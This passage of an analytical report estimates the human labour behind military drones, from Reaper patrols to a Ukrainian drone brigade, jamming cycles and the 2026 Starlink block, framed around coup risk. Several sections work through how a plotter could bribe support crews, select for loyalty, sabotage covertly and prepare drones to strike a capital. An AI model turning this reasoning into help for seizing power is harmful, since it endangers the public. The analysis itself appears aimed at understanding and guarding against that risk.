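The patrols continued through all this because the remaining crews worked more. Lieutenant General Otto told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews had been "surging for essentially seven straight years", with six-day weeks. The Air Force was losing a net four pilots a month, which he said was equivalent to losing another patrol every two months. He wanted to cut the number of patrols from 65 to 60, and GAO recorded 60 in 2015. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) reports that the Air Force also planned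 to move some of the work to Air National Guard units.

The authorised posts included time for rest and training, so leaving a fifth of them unfilled mostly reduced that time. A walkout of a few days by one pilot in five would therefore probably not ground the force. Grounding it would require many more people to refuse, or a refusal concentrated at one base or in one job that nobody else could cover.

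GAO counted aircrews, and there is less evidence on mechanics. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2011 that the Air Force was short of technicians and mechanics as well as pilots and analysts, but gave no number for them.

Private contractors filled part of the gap. The newspaper counted at least a dozen contractor companies and wrote that American drone operations would "grind to a halt" without them. Air Force Special Operations Command employed 165 civilians to analyse video and other intelligence. Another 300 supported other Air Force drones at ten bases in the United States, Germany and South Korea, mostly in technical jobs. Many of these 300 were military retirees who had kept their security clearances.

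Norton found contractors most often in maintenance at deployed bases, though some special units also used them to launch and recover aircraft. By January 2016, their work had moved closer to combat. *Contractors in the “Kill Chain”?* (Kels, 2016) discusses Air Force contracts that included operating Reapers.

These contractors are outside the military justice code that governs service members, so one who walks out of a hangar risks losing his job, while an airman who does the same risks a court martial. Refusing is therefore less risky for a contractor, but he may not be more likely to refuse, since a plotter with money could renew his contract on better terms.

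### What automation removes

The Air Force has long wanted to automate more of the work. In a briefing on the years to 2047, it looked forward to drones that "use automated control" (U.S. Air Force, 2009). Its Reaper training manual now treats launch and recovery by line-of-sight radio as a separate category (U.S. Air Force), which suggests that crews can also launch and land the drone over a longer link, presumably by satellite. If so, the pilots who handle takeoff and landing could move to the United States, but the mechanics would have to stay with the aircraft.

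Deptula's breakdown gives a rough limit on how many people such changes could replace. Automatic takeoff and landing would at best remove the six pilots and sensor operators in the launch group. If one crew in the control station could fly two aircraft at once, each patrol would need seven mission crew instead of fourteen. Removing every pilot and sensor operator would cut the total by 12 per cent, from 171 to 151.

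Software that could watch the video would replace far more people, because up to 52 people in the intelligence group do something other than maintenance. Without them, 99 people would be left. The 53 at the launch base would make up more than half of the patrol, compared with 31 per cent before. So automating the flying and the watching would leave a coup plotter with fewer people to win over, but a larger share of them would physically work on the aircraft.

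Deptula's breakdown dates from 2012 at the latest and GAO's crew numbers end in September 2019, so it is uncertain how many Air Force posts automation has removed since. Having one crew fly two aircraft would not necessarily reduce the number of people, either. The Air Force spent most of these years short of patrols that its commanders wanted, and might have used any spare crews to fly more of them.

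### From the Reaper to the small drone

The Reaper's staffing ratio does not apply to a force of cheaper drones. At 43 people per aircraft, the 200,000 drones that Molloy estimates Ukraine used up each month would need 8.6 million people. Wheeler estimates that a Reaper cost about $30 million with its share of the ground equipment, so it made sense to keep a team of mechanics for it. Reapers also survived long enough to be worth repairing. A public database that Wheeler cites listed four crashes in 2011, or one for about every 24,000 flight hours, though he thinks the list is incomplete. An FPV drone normally makes one attack and operates without a runway, satellite link or room full of analysts.

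As with the Reaper, keeping continuous watch over a city takes several people for each post, whatever the machine, and fewer can manage only for as long as they can go without rest. A force of small electric drones would falter sooner than a force of Reapers if its support crew left, because an armed Reaper flies for 14 hours before anyone has to touch it, whereas a small drone needs a fresh battery many times in that period. But a plotter could also replace the small drones' crew sooner, since a newcomer can learn to swap batteries in an afternoon and a Reaper pilot takes a year to train.

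## A Ukrainian drone brigade: its people, its losses and its resupply

The 414th Separate Brigade of Unmanned Systems, known as Magyar's Birds, is one of the best-documented drone units in Ukraine, partly because its founder, Robert Brovdi, likes numbers and gives many interviews. Brovdi, whose call sign is Magyar or Madyar, traded grain before the invasion and bought his unit's first drones himself. Since June 2025 he has commanded the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the Ukrainian military that now includes the brigade.

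The brigade began as a reconnaissance group of 26 people in May 2022, according to its official page (the Unmanned Systems Forces' *414th Separate Brigade of Unmanned Systems “Magyar’s Birds”*). The group had grown into a battalion by January 2024 and a brigade by that December, and it doubled to 12 battalions in October 2025. An enthusiasts' database estimates that the brigade has between 1,501 and 3,000 people (MilitaryLand's *414th Unmanned Strike Aviation Brigade*), but that estimate may predate the doubling.

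### The people behind one pilot

When American visitors ask Brovdi which drone is best, he answers that the best drone is an ecosystem. He counts 15 interlocking functions in his unit and says that "a whole machine must work behind" each pilot who makes a kill. The drone news site DroneXL reported these remarks in March 2026 from his interview with The Economist, but named only four of the functions: jamming, surveillance, mine-laying and making explosives.

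When the unit was still a regiment, Brovdi described more of its jobs to Ukraine's state news agency (Ukrinform's *Robert “Magyar” Browdy* (2024)). The table combines his account with the brigade's current vacancies. The last column is an estimate of what would happen if each group stopped work.

| Group | Work | Effect of a walkout |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots and navigators | Fly the drone and follow its route on a map | Their attacks stop at once |
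| Sappers and explosives makers | Make, adapt and fit the charges | Attacks stop when the armed stock runs out |
| Repair technicians | Restore bombers, satellite terminals and other equipment | Working machines dwindle over days |
| Drivers and vehicle mechanics | Move crews and supplies; rebuild wrecked trucks | Launch sites run short within a day or so |
| Detection and jamming operators | Find enemy drones and cut their control links | Crews face more attacks |
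| Analysts and software developers | Study the results and maintain the unit's systems | Attacks continue but with poorer information |

The brigade does not publish the share of its people who fly, but a 2026 Kyiv Post report on about ten experienced units that attack Russian supply routes allows a rough estimate. Each unit typically has 300 to 500 people and can fly at most 30 to 40 attack drones at once. If each drone needs a pilot and a navigator, 12 to 27 per cent of a unit's people are flying when it has the most drones in the air. The share trained to fly could be higher, since some would be resting. For comparison, pilots and sensor operators made up 12 per cent of the people behind a Reaper patrol.

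The mechanics are probably a smaller group than the pilots. Brovdi told Ukrinform that the regiment had an engineering service of 100 people, which would be 3 to 7 per cent of a unit of 1,501 to 3,000. A plotter could probably manage for a few days with far fewer than all 100.

Flying and repair are also less separate than the table suggests. The Ukrainian Land Forces' vacancy *DJI Mavic Pilot* is for someone to fly, configure and repair small reconnaissance quadcopters, and it requires soldering experience. In another, the pilot's job includes servicing heavy bombers during missions (Ukrainian Land Forces' *Strike Bomber Pilot*). Pilots like these could keep some drones flying through a technicians' strike, though repairs would leave them less time to fly.

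Brovdi told Ukrinform that he rejected 80 per cent of applicants, asked each recruit 94 questions and sent anyone he suspected of lying for a polygraph test. He wanted to keep out enemy agents, heavy drinkers and drug addicts. A commander planning a coup could use the same procedure to select for personal loyalty, and would have the most freedom to do so in a unit that recruits its own staff.

Bribes might also work better on the support crew than on the pilots. The brigade's recent vacancies offer 50,000 to 120,000, presumably in hryvnias a month, for combat roles such as radar operator and sapper, and 20,000 to 50,000 for non-combat roles such as logistics sergeant and analyst. Doubling the sergeant's pay would cost a coup plotter less than doubling a well-paid pilot's.

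### Growing forces and the labour they save

The Unmanned Systems Forces had about 2.2 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel after Brovdi's first 100 days in command, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* (2025). He wants to raise that to 5 per cent, which he says would be enough to cover the entire front. If Ukraine's military has about 900,000 people, the branch would grow from about 20,000 to 45,000. These figures leave out the many drone crews that belong to other brigades.

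Russia's drone force is larger by Ukrainian accounts, which count drone troops across the whole Russian military. Buderatskyi and Protz (2026) report Brovdi's figures in *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*. He counted 86,000 people at New Year, 100,000 on 1 April and 114,000 in early May. He said Russia planned to reach 168,000 by the end of the year, but warned that some of the numbers might be false or inflated.

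Other officials give figures that partly support him. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, described a Russian plan for a drone force of 165,500 (UNITED24 Media's *Russia plans to expand drone forces to 165,500 by year end*). In June, however, he said Russia had recruited only 14,500 drone troops on contract since January, about a fifth of its target (ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia*). Both men could be right if Russia filled many posts by transferring soldiers from other units.

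The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* forecasts that Russia will form around 190 unmanned systems battalions. At 300 to 500 people each, they would have 57,000 to 95,000 people in total. If the Ukrainian totals are also right, either they include many people outside the new battalions or the battalions are larger.

These growing headcounts are in tension with the claim in the KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025) that autonomy is "reducing human workload", but they do not refute it. An army can need less labour for each drone and still enlarge its drone force because it wants to fly far more drones. The claim depends on output per person, and the published numbers don't show whether that has risen or fallen.

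In August 2025 the Unmanned Systems Forces hit just over 21,000 verified targets, by their own count. By May 2026 they were hitting 35,000 to 40,000 a month, according to LB.ua's *A 25-km exclusion zone on both sides* (2026). If the branch had 20,000 people both times, monthly hits per person would have risen from about one to nearly two. But in October 2025 it was planning to more than double its numbers (ArmyInform's *From regiments to brigades* (2025)). If it had reached 40,000 people by May, each person would have been hitting slightly fewer targets than before. A "target" can also be anything from an antenna to a tank.

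Brovdi has a more immediate reason to use people sparingly. In January 2026 he told his commanders to move crews back from the battlefield and strike from a distance, to make up for replacements he did not expect to receive (ArmyInform's *We Destroy Three Enemy Battalions Per Day. It’s Not Enough* (2026)). Better machines may therefore be filling gaps in the ranks without making anyone redundant.

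A coup leader needs a much smaller force than either army. Brovdi's goal is 45,000 people for a front that Matlack and colleagues put at about 1,000 kilometres, or 45 people per kilometre. At the same density, a ten-kilometre ring around a government district would take 450 people, about the size of one of the units that Kyiv Post describes. The comparison is crude, since the front is many kilometres deep and has an army on the other side.

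### How a drone fails

An FPV drone can fail at any point between the crate and the target. Jammers work best at close range, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 10,000 times stronger. Pilots can avoid some jammers by changing frequency, and a drone on an optical fibre has no radio link to jam. Brovdi said in an interview, summarised by LB.ua, that Russian assault troops set up portable jammers around their positions and advance "under a dome" that no standard drone can enter.

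Soldiers also shoot drones down with rifles, and armies destroy them with interceptor drones. Operators in Brovdi's unit tune in to an enemy drone's video to see what its pilot sees, then jam the controls. This works best on drones with older analogue video. Molloy notes that a digital link that hops between frequencies is much harder to intercept.

Bad weather hampers drones. Pilots steer by camera, so fog can hide the target from them. Strong wind pushes a light aircraft off course, and cold reduces the energy a battery delivers. Brovdi concedes that artillery can fire in fog, though somebody still has to find the target.

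The support crew can do more about faults than about any other part of the problem. Brovdi lists charges that fail to explode or explode too early, and he blames many of these failures on makeshift electronic triggers. The FPV drones that the state supplied in 2024 often came with weak batteries, so his technicians replaced the batteries on delivery.

Results also depend on the pilot's skill. Soldiers hear an FPV drone from 200 or 300 metres away and scatter, which makes them harder to hit than vehicles. Inexperienced crews also lose more reusable drones. When Brovdi took in more than two dozen crews from the police, border guards and territorial defence for training, his unit's losses rose while the new crews got used to the conditions.

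A calculation with invented figures shows how these causes combine. Suppose that 90 per cent of drones work properly after launch, 60 per cent of those get past the jamming and 85 per cent of the remainder escape gunfire and interceptors. Suppose also that pilots hit the target with 80 per cent of the drones that are left, and that 85 per cent of those drones' charges explode. The overall success rate is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 31 per cent, even though every step except getting past the jamming succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time.

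By the same calculation, an unwilling support crew could cut the success rate from 31 to 15 per cent without openly refusing to work. Its careless work would only have to reduce the share of drones that fly properly and the share of charges that explode to 60 per cent each. Nobody could prove sabotage from a single failure, because most drones fail anyway. A unit with good records would soon notice the fall, but perhaps not within the few days that a coup lasts. Over 100 flights, a fall of that size is about three and a half times the usual random variation, and Brovdi's crews log every loss within seconds and every hit within a minute.

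### Losses, then and now

The best-known early estimates of drone losses come from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues found that in the first months of the invasion a quadcopter survived about three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone about six (*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, 2022). Watling and Reynolds put Ukraine's losses at around 10,000 drones a month in *Meatgrinder* (2023). They later reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target (*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, 2025).

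Ukraine's consumption has since grown, and Molloy estimates it at 200,000 drones a month for 2025. Molloy's figure for 2024, 10,000 a month, seems too low. ICDS reported that the defence ministry delivered 1.2 million drones in the first eleven months of that year, or about 109,000 a month, and the army is unlikely to have left nine-tenths of them in storage. The 10,000 figure fits 2023 better.

Brovdi's December 2024 estimate matches RUSI's. He told Ukrinform that 20 to 40 per cent of FPV drones hit their target, depending on the unit, and he used 22 per cent to calculate costs. His later report for the whole branch gives 402,000 flights in 100 days, nearly half of them strike missions, and 76,859 targets destroyed or damaged. That is roughly 38 targets for every 100 strike missions. This figure only approximates an FPV success rate because it includes bombers, which can hit several targets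 in one flight.

The figures for 2026 are higher but less precise. For March, Syrskyi reported more than 11,000 drone missions a day and over 150,000 verified targets in total, or about 44 targets per 100 missions. His mission count combines different kinds of drone and may include reconnaissance flights. In August, Brovdi said his forces could destroy even the most heavily defended target in Crimea with an average of three drones, wherever they had a Starlink satellite connection (Arhirova (2026), in *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea is just getting started*). He was describing longer-range drones, and he chose the example to impress.

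Most of these numbers probably overstate how well ordinary units perform. Brovdi admitted that pilots with outdated drones hid their failures because they feared a commander would send them to the infantry or back to training. The military also awards points for verified hits, so crews have a much stronger reason to film every success than to report every drone that failed.

Reusable drones now last far longer than RUSI's figure of three flights, at least in this unit. In 2024 each reconnaissance crew lost 7.5 Mavic quadcopters a month in 600 to 650 missions, or one every 80 to 87 flights. The regiment lost 22 heavy bomber drones a month in 2,500 missions, or about one every 114 flights.

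The bombers survive that long partly because technicians repair them. A manufacturer in Kyiv took about two weeks to return a damaged bomber, and warned that the warranty would lapse if the regiment opened the machines itself. Brovdi replied that the drone would be destroyed before its warranty expired. He sent his men on the manufacturer's training course, bought spare parts and set up a workshop. One bomber came back damaged at night, reached the workshop within a couple of hours and took off again about five hours later.

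Suppose a bomber flies for five nights between breakdowns. If each repair takes two weeks, the bomber is available for 5 nights in every 19, and a unit needs 38 bombers to have ten ready. If technicians in the unit's own workshop can repair it in one night, readiness rises from 26 to 83 per cent and 12 bombers are enough. Suppose the technicians then walk out, and one in five of the working bombers breaks down each night. About half would still be flying after three nights and a fifth after a week. That would badly weaken a long occupation of a capital, but a plotter who needed only three days might accept those losses.

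Brovdi's cost figures suggest why he could not simply do without mechanics. A $16,000 bomber that makes 100 flights and scores 150 hits costs about $107 per hit, before counting ammunition. He put the cost of an FPV hit at $1,500. (The published interview gives the price of an FPV drone as $3,000, but $1,500 per hit at his success rate of 22 per cent implies about $330.) A plotter who distrusted his mechanics could replace the bombers, which need a repair crew, with FPV drones, but each hit would cost about 14 times as much.

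### From strikes to hours of work

The support crew's work on FPV drones depends on how many successful strikes the commander wants. If he wants S hits a day and a fraction p of the drones succeed, the crew has to deliver, unpack, test and arm S ÷ p drones a day. The table shows the work needed for 25 hits a day. It assumes 30 minutes of preparation per drone, which is within the range in *From repair to innovation*, and uses the output of the workshop that Euromaidan Press visited, where each worker prepares about 6.5 drones a day.

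| Success rate | Drones per day | Drones per month | Preparation hours per day | Workshop staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 | 3,750 | 63 | 19 |
| 30% | 83 | 2,500 | 42 | 13 |
| 40% | 63 | 1,875 | 31 | 10 |

The middle row looks realistic. OSW estimates that a brigade could use about 2,500 FPV drones a month. A typical battalion workshop has ten to twelve soldiers, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point based on interviews with Ukrainian marines.

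If three people take 20 minutes to fit charges to four drones, arming adds 15 minutes of labour per drone, or 21 hours a day at the 30 per cent rate. Preparation and arming together then take 63 hours of labour a day, or two and a half hours for every successful strike. This excludes driving, flying, charging batteries and factory work.

The drones' success rate matters as much as the technicians' speed. Raising it from 20 to 40 per cent halves the number of drones to prepare for the same results, and therefore the work. A better radio link can thus reduce the number of technicians a plotter needs, even if none of their work is automated.

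The 414th works on a larger scale. According to its official page, it hits more than 17,500 targets a month. If FPV drones hit all of them at a 30 per cent success rate, the brigade would need about 58,000 drones a month and 300 people to prepare them. The real number of drones must be lower, because bombers and other aircraft hit some of the targets.

A coup would probably need far fewer strikes. Ten hits a day for three days would take 100 drones, again assuming a 30 per cent success rate, and three technicians could prepare those in about five days. They would be doing their normal job and would not need to know that the drones were meant for the capital. The success rate there might be higher than at the front, since troops caught by surprise may have no jammers ready, or lower, since buildings block radio signals. Charging, storage and the drive to the launch site would still involve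 other people.

### How drones reach the brigade in 2026

Ukrainian volunteers once paid for much of the country's drone force. In late 2024 Brovdi said his regiment needed up to 100 million hryvnias a month and that its funding was irregular and insufficient. By his 100-day report the following year, the state was supplying enough drones, and the force had not held a public fundraiser since March. The brigade still receives donations, and in March 2026 it used gifts made through a government fundraising app to buy 29 interceptor drones (UNITED24's *Magyar Birds Purchased 29 Chaklun Interceptor Drones* (2026)).

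Brigades can also choose some of their drones through the defence ministry's ordering platform. Units earn points for verified hits and spend them on drones and other equipment, so successful units get more drones. Brovdi has pushed hard for this system (Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026)). It also gives the ministry leverage over units that depend on the points, because the ministry could stop filling a mutinous brigade's orders. This would affect the brigade only once its stocks ran low.

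Russia relies more on central orders. In the interview that LB.ua summarised, Brovdi said that Moscow had ordered 1.1 million Molniya strike drones and cut their price from between $3,000 and $4,000 to $1,500. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia copies Ukraine's drone force model and boosts UAV numbers on front* (2026) reports that he sees Russia's practice of equipping crews centrally as an additional problem for Ukraine. A central system would help a coup plotter who controlled the ministry, but it would be dangerous for one who led only a single brigade.

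Drones are only part of what a crew consumes. By Brovdi's count, a Mavic crew needs more than 75 different items, including a Starlink terminal, a mast and a signal booster. It also needs a vehicle, with tyres for each season. In 2025 the Unmanned Systems Forces had a central warehouse of over a million items for their 12 units, from batteries and radios to pickups and 900 mobile jammers. The state paid for none of these items. A force with privately funded supplies could keep operating for longer after its government cut it off, although this warehouse did not stock drones.

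Funding problems can delay supplies even when factories have spare capacity. Brovdi told Arhirova in August 2026 that his forces had only 14 per cent of the equipment needed for a full campaign in Crimea. He blamed late payments from partners rather than a lack of production.

Even with steady deliveries, the workshop's technicians rebuild battery packs, print spare parts, strengthen antennas and change the software so that commercial drones no longer transmit their identity or location, according to the Modern War Institute. Other specialists adapt munitions for drones to carry. By the 100-day report, Brovdi's forces were producing 51 types of drone ammunition in-house and aimed to make 120,000 munitions a month. A newcomer could quickly take over some of the workshop's tasks, but working with explosives is dangerous, and few commanders would want a beginner to do it.

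Some of this work can be done in a van. The Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, a state-sponsored paramilitary organisation, has developed mobile repair shops for Ukraine that cost about $36,000 each. Each has 3D printers, soldering stations and room for two technicians, and can run for two days without outside power.

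## Radio and software updates in the contest between drones and jammers

A technician can fix a broken motor, but even a working drone becomes useless once the enemy learns to jam its radio. Someone then has to change the radio or its software, and fewer people can do that than can solder. These specialists could matter more to a coup plotter than a much larger number of mechanics, provided that his drones would soon fail without such changes.

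### One turn of the cycle

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video it sends back. The enemy listens for these signals, estimates their frequencies, and transmits noise there. *Eyewitness to war* describes Schwennesen's January 2026 visit to a Ukrainian workshop whose engineers worried more about the video than the commands. They told him that Russian jammers try to fill the pilot's screen with static and seldom try to take over the aircraft. The command link has held up better, partly because Ukrainian developers have adapted hobbyists' software to detect jamming and switch channels automatically.

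When drones start to fail, pilots tell their workshop, where engineers first decide whether the cause is jamming or an ordinary fault. If it is jamming and the radios can use other channels, the engineers change the settings. The Modern War Institute found that units often change frequencies and tactics within hours. Radios that cannot use other channels need a new part. The engineers test the change and install it on the remaining drones, and pilots fly with it until the enemy finds the new signals.

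According to *From Shahed to Geran*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia's engineers also try out improvised changes to the long-range Geran drone in combat, then standardise the successful ones and drop the rest.

Jammers need support crews too. Jeff Fischer, a former US Air Force electronic warfare officer, told a conference that captured Russian systems worked magnificently on American test ranges, where trained crews and good technicians ran them. He said Russian systems did much worse in Ukraine, where maintenance was patchy and crews were tired (Breaking Defense, *'They're also learning'*, 2023).

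### How long an advantage lasts

The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), from an Australian defence think tank, estimates that a new technology stayed in service for about seven months in 2022 and only four to six weeks by early 2025. It gives no source for these figures.

Officers at the 2023 conference thought the cycle was shorter than The Strategist's figure for that year. Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force said developers had eight weeks to develop each new version. Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer, said that whatever he showed the audience would be obsolete within two months.

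Estimates from 2026 are vaguer. Euronews (2026) reports that Ukrainian teams have cut their design and deployment cycles from months to weeks. In September, however, Maria Berlinska, head of the Ukrainian project Victory Drones, said that technology at the front can change within several months (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*).

| Period | Estimate | Who made it | What it measures |
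|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 7 months | The Strategist | Time a technology stays in service |
| 2023 | 5 to 6 months | The Strategist | The same |
| 2023 | 8 weeks | Crawford | Time between versions |
| 2023 | 2 months | Kalinin | Time until a drone is obsolete |
| 2024 | 3 to 4 months | The Strategist | Time a technology stays in service |
| Early 2025 | 4 to 6 weeks | The Strategist | The same |
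| April 2026 | Weeks | Euronews | Time to design and deploy a change |
| September 2026 | Several months | Berlinska | Time in which the front's technology can change |

These estimates measure different things. A maker can release a new version every eight weeks while the underlying technology stays useful for half a year, so Crawford and The Strategist could both be right about 2023. The cycle probably shortened between 2022 and early 2025, but the later estimates don't show it shortening further.

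How long an advantage lasts varies far more between cases than the table suggests. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how Russian units fitted their drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. They first flew the medium-range BM-35 with a terminal on 15 January 2026, and SpaceX began blocking the terminals on about 1 February, 17 days later. The cheaper Molniya had carried Starlink since early November, so its advantage lasted about three months. Drones steered through an optical fibre, which Russia began using effectively in mid-2024, still resist jamming more than two years later.

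Many advantages don't last long because the other side copies them. An older report by CNAS, another Washington think tank, argues that neither side gained a decisive edge from drones, partly because each quickly imitated the other, often with parts that anyone could buy.

### What software can change

Software can change how a radio uses its existing parts, but it cannot make an antenna receive signals it was not built for. Who has to do the work therefore depends on whether a change requires only new software or also new hardware.

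| Change | What it needs | Who does it | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a channel the radio already covers | Software | Unit workshop | Hours |
| Recognise new camouflage | Software | Volunteer programmers, with images from the unit | Days |
| Move to a band the radio does not cover | New radio, often a new antenna | Manufacturer makes it, technicians fit it | Overnight, with spares at hand |
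| Resist jamming of satellite navigation | Special antenna | Manufacturer | No figure |
| Follow a target without the pilot | Computing module and its software | Specialist company | No figure |

*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army journal article by West, Keene and colleagues, describes the cases behind the second and third rows. In mid-2022 Russian troops adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new pictures to volunteers working remotely, who retrained the software, and a patch reached the drones within days. In the other case, jamming cut the radio links of some ground robots during a NATO exercise. Technicians fitted different radios and an optical link overnight, which they could do only because the robots had modular parts.

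Changes to hardware depend more on factories. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian expert Serhiy Beskrestnov expected Russia's Geran drones to carry 20-element antennas from September 2026. Such an antenna combines the signals from its elements so that it can largely ignore signals from the jammer's direction. A software update can improve how the antenna combines them, but adding elements requires new hardware.

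New hardware also takes more labour than new software. Suppose a brigade has 2,500 FPV drones, about the number OSW thinks one could use in a month, and fitting a new radio takes 20 minutes. Ten technicians working 12 hours a day would need about a week to do the 833 hours of work. If loading new software took two minutes per drone, they could finish within a day. A week is a large part of the four to six weeks that an advantage lasts. A plotter with 100 drones would need only 33 hours of labour for the same hardware change, so he would be more likely to lack the right parts, or somebody who knew which parts were right, than the labour to fit them.

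The division of labor between soldiers and civilians is loose. Schwennesen found that engineers in the combat unit worked directly with private developers and wrote some of their own firmware. The Kyiv School of Economics reports that volunteers and military engineers could adapt one widely used radio system quickly because its design was open. Open designs also make an uncooperative programmer easier to replace, since a successor can at least read the code.

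### Testing, delivery and too many versions

A technician usually updates an FPV drone by connecting it to a computer on a workbench. Larger machines can receive software over a data link. West and colleagues think an update should ideally arrive within 24 to 48 hours of the observation that prompted it, which leaves little time for testing.

Ukrainian units do much of their testing in combat. The technicians Schwennesen met also tested each drone before anyone added the explosive. Those tests would catch a broken receiver, but perhaps not one that failed only near a Russian jammer. West and colleagues warn that changes made this way bypass an army's normal equipment checks, so a unit could introduce a new fault when it installs a fix.

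Full certification can take even longer. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the volunteer organisation Dignitas Ukraine, told The Strategist that her group invented a mobile drone repair workshop in early 2023 and then waited nine months for approval, although it had written the criteria itself. That is longer than any estimate in the table of how long a technology lasts. A mobile workshop becomes outdated more slowly than a radio, but the same delay would have made most radio updates pointless.

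Using many different drone models makes fixes harder to test. OSW (2025) found that the number of new companies in Ukraine's aircraft industry, most of them drone makers, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, with another 107 in the first four months of 2025. Brigades can buy from many of them, and The Strategist calls the result a "zoo of incompatible systems". A fix for one radio may not work on another, and a controller with new software may fail to connect to a drone with the old version. If one engineer needs a day to adapt and test a fix for each model, a workshop with five models needs five days of work, but one with 30 needs 30, and the enemy may have adapted again by the time it finishes.

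That disorder offers some protection against a coup. A hostile update that disables or takes over one model doesn't affect the others, so a plotter who wanted to control a mixed fleet through its software would need access to many suppliers. Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers relies on the same effect. Standard models would make the engineers more efficient, but a plotter would also gain more by corrupting one engineer.

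### Cables and onboard tracking

Fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam, because they unwind a thin glass cable that carries the commands and the video. Armies have steered missiles by wire for decades. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) reports that the range of Russian models grew from about seven kilometres in early spring 2025 to about 20 that summer. Fibre-optic models now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych 2026, in *20% to 70%*).

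Trees can snag the cable, which cuts the pilot off, and the longer-range models carry a warhead of only 1.5 to 3 kilograms. Each drone also needs its own spool. A brigade that flew 2,500 FPV drones a month, 70 per cent of them with ten-kilometre spools, would use 17,500 kilometres of fibre. The unit needs fewer radio specialists but more deliveries, and it comes to depend on whoever makes the fibre. However, its stock of spools would probably outlast a short coup.

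Fibre has ended one part of the contest with jammers, but workshops still have much to redesign. The spool adds weight and takes up space, and engineers on both sides have looked for ways to use its hollow centre. Schwennesen was told that Russians pack it with explosive, although the surrounding fibre dampens the blast, and that Ukrainians were trying to fit electronics there.

Onboard tracking is another way around jamming. The pilot chooses a target while the video is still good, and the drone's computer then follows the target in the image and steers towards it. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, this works from 500 to 5,000 metres away, depending on the camera and the software. A jammer beside the target is strongest over the last few hundred metres, but by then the drone no longer needs the pilot's signal.

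Other drones find their own way over longer distances by comparing the ground with stored images. Beskrestnov says that two zones of jamming over Kyiv stop Iranian-designed Shaheds, on which the Geran is based, when they rely on satellite navigation or radio, but that autonomous ones still get through (UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*).

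These drones need more electronics. They also need a steady supply of new images, because terrain changes with the seasons and with shelling, and troops change their camouflage. West and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines got past a surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes, because its training images had shown nothing similar. They thought the trick would have failed on later days if somebody had retrained the system. Tracking therefore reduces the work on radios but adds work for people who collect images, train models and check the results.

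### The Starlink restriction

In early 2026, SpaceX showed how much an outside provider can do without handling the drones. Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals through unofficial imports, with accounts in the names of people in third countries. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, says evidence of this emerged as early as 2024. By January 2026, Russian forces were using the terminals to coordinate troops and to steer drones far behind the Ukrainian front. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Beskrestnov recorded drones with Starlink attacking Kyiv on 26 January.

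An attack on a passenger train, evidently the one in Kharkiv region on 27 January that killed at least five people, prompted the restriction. It came in two steps, which probably explains why sources date it differently. By 31 January, terminals were shutting down if they moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour. TechSpot reported that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, posted on 1 February that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist, a register of approved terminals. OSW (2026) dates the disconnection of unregistered terminals to 5 February.

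The speed limit would have cut off a BM-35, which flies at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour, but not a reconnaissance drone flying at 50 or a terminal in a trench. The whitelist covered all three. Ukrainian soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and civilians registered theirs through public service centres. The system also limits where terminals work, according to Janes.

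For several days Russian units had to rely mainly on older communications. A deputy battalion commander near Lyman said Russian pilots were passing information by radio, which he could intercept (Post (2026), in *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*). A source in the Ukrainian General Staff reported fewer attacks in some areas (bne IntelliNews (2026), in *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*). The outage also reportedly helped several Ukrainian counterattacks (Euromaidan Press (2026), in *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink*). These accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which had good reason to advertise its success, but the Russian scramble for substitutes suggests that the disruption was real.

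It was also partly temporary. Beskrestnov said that by 9 February Russia had begun sending large numbers of terminals for its own satellites to the front and was using more mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals. Two weeks later the Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already weakening Russia's long-range strikes on supply routes but was unlikely to end attacks nearer the front. According to Ukrainian sources cited by blue News, Russia also tried to get round the whitelist through bribery and pressure, so the register's security depended on the people who could add terminals to it.

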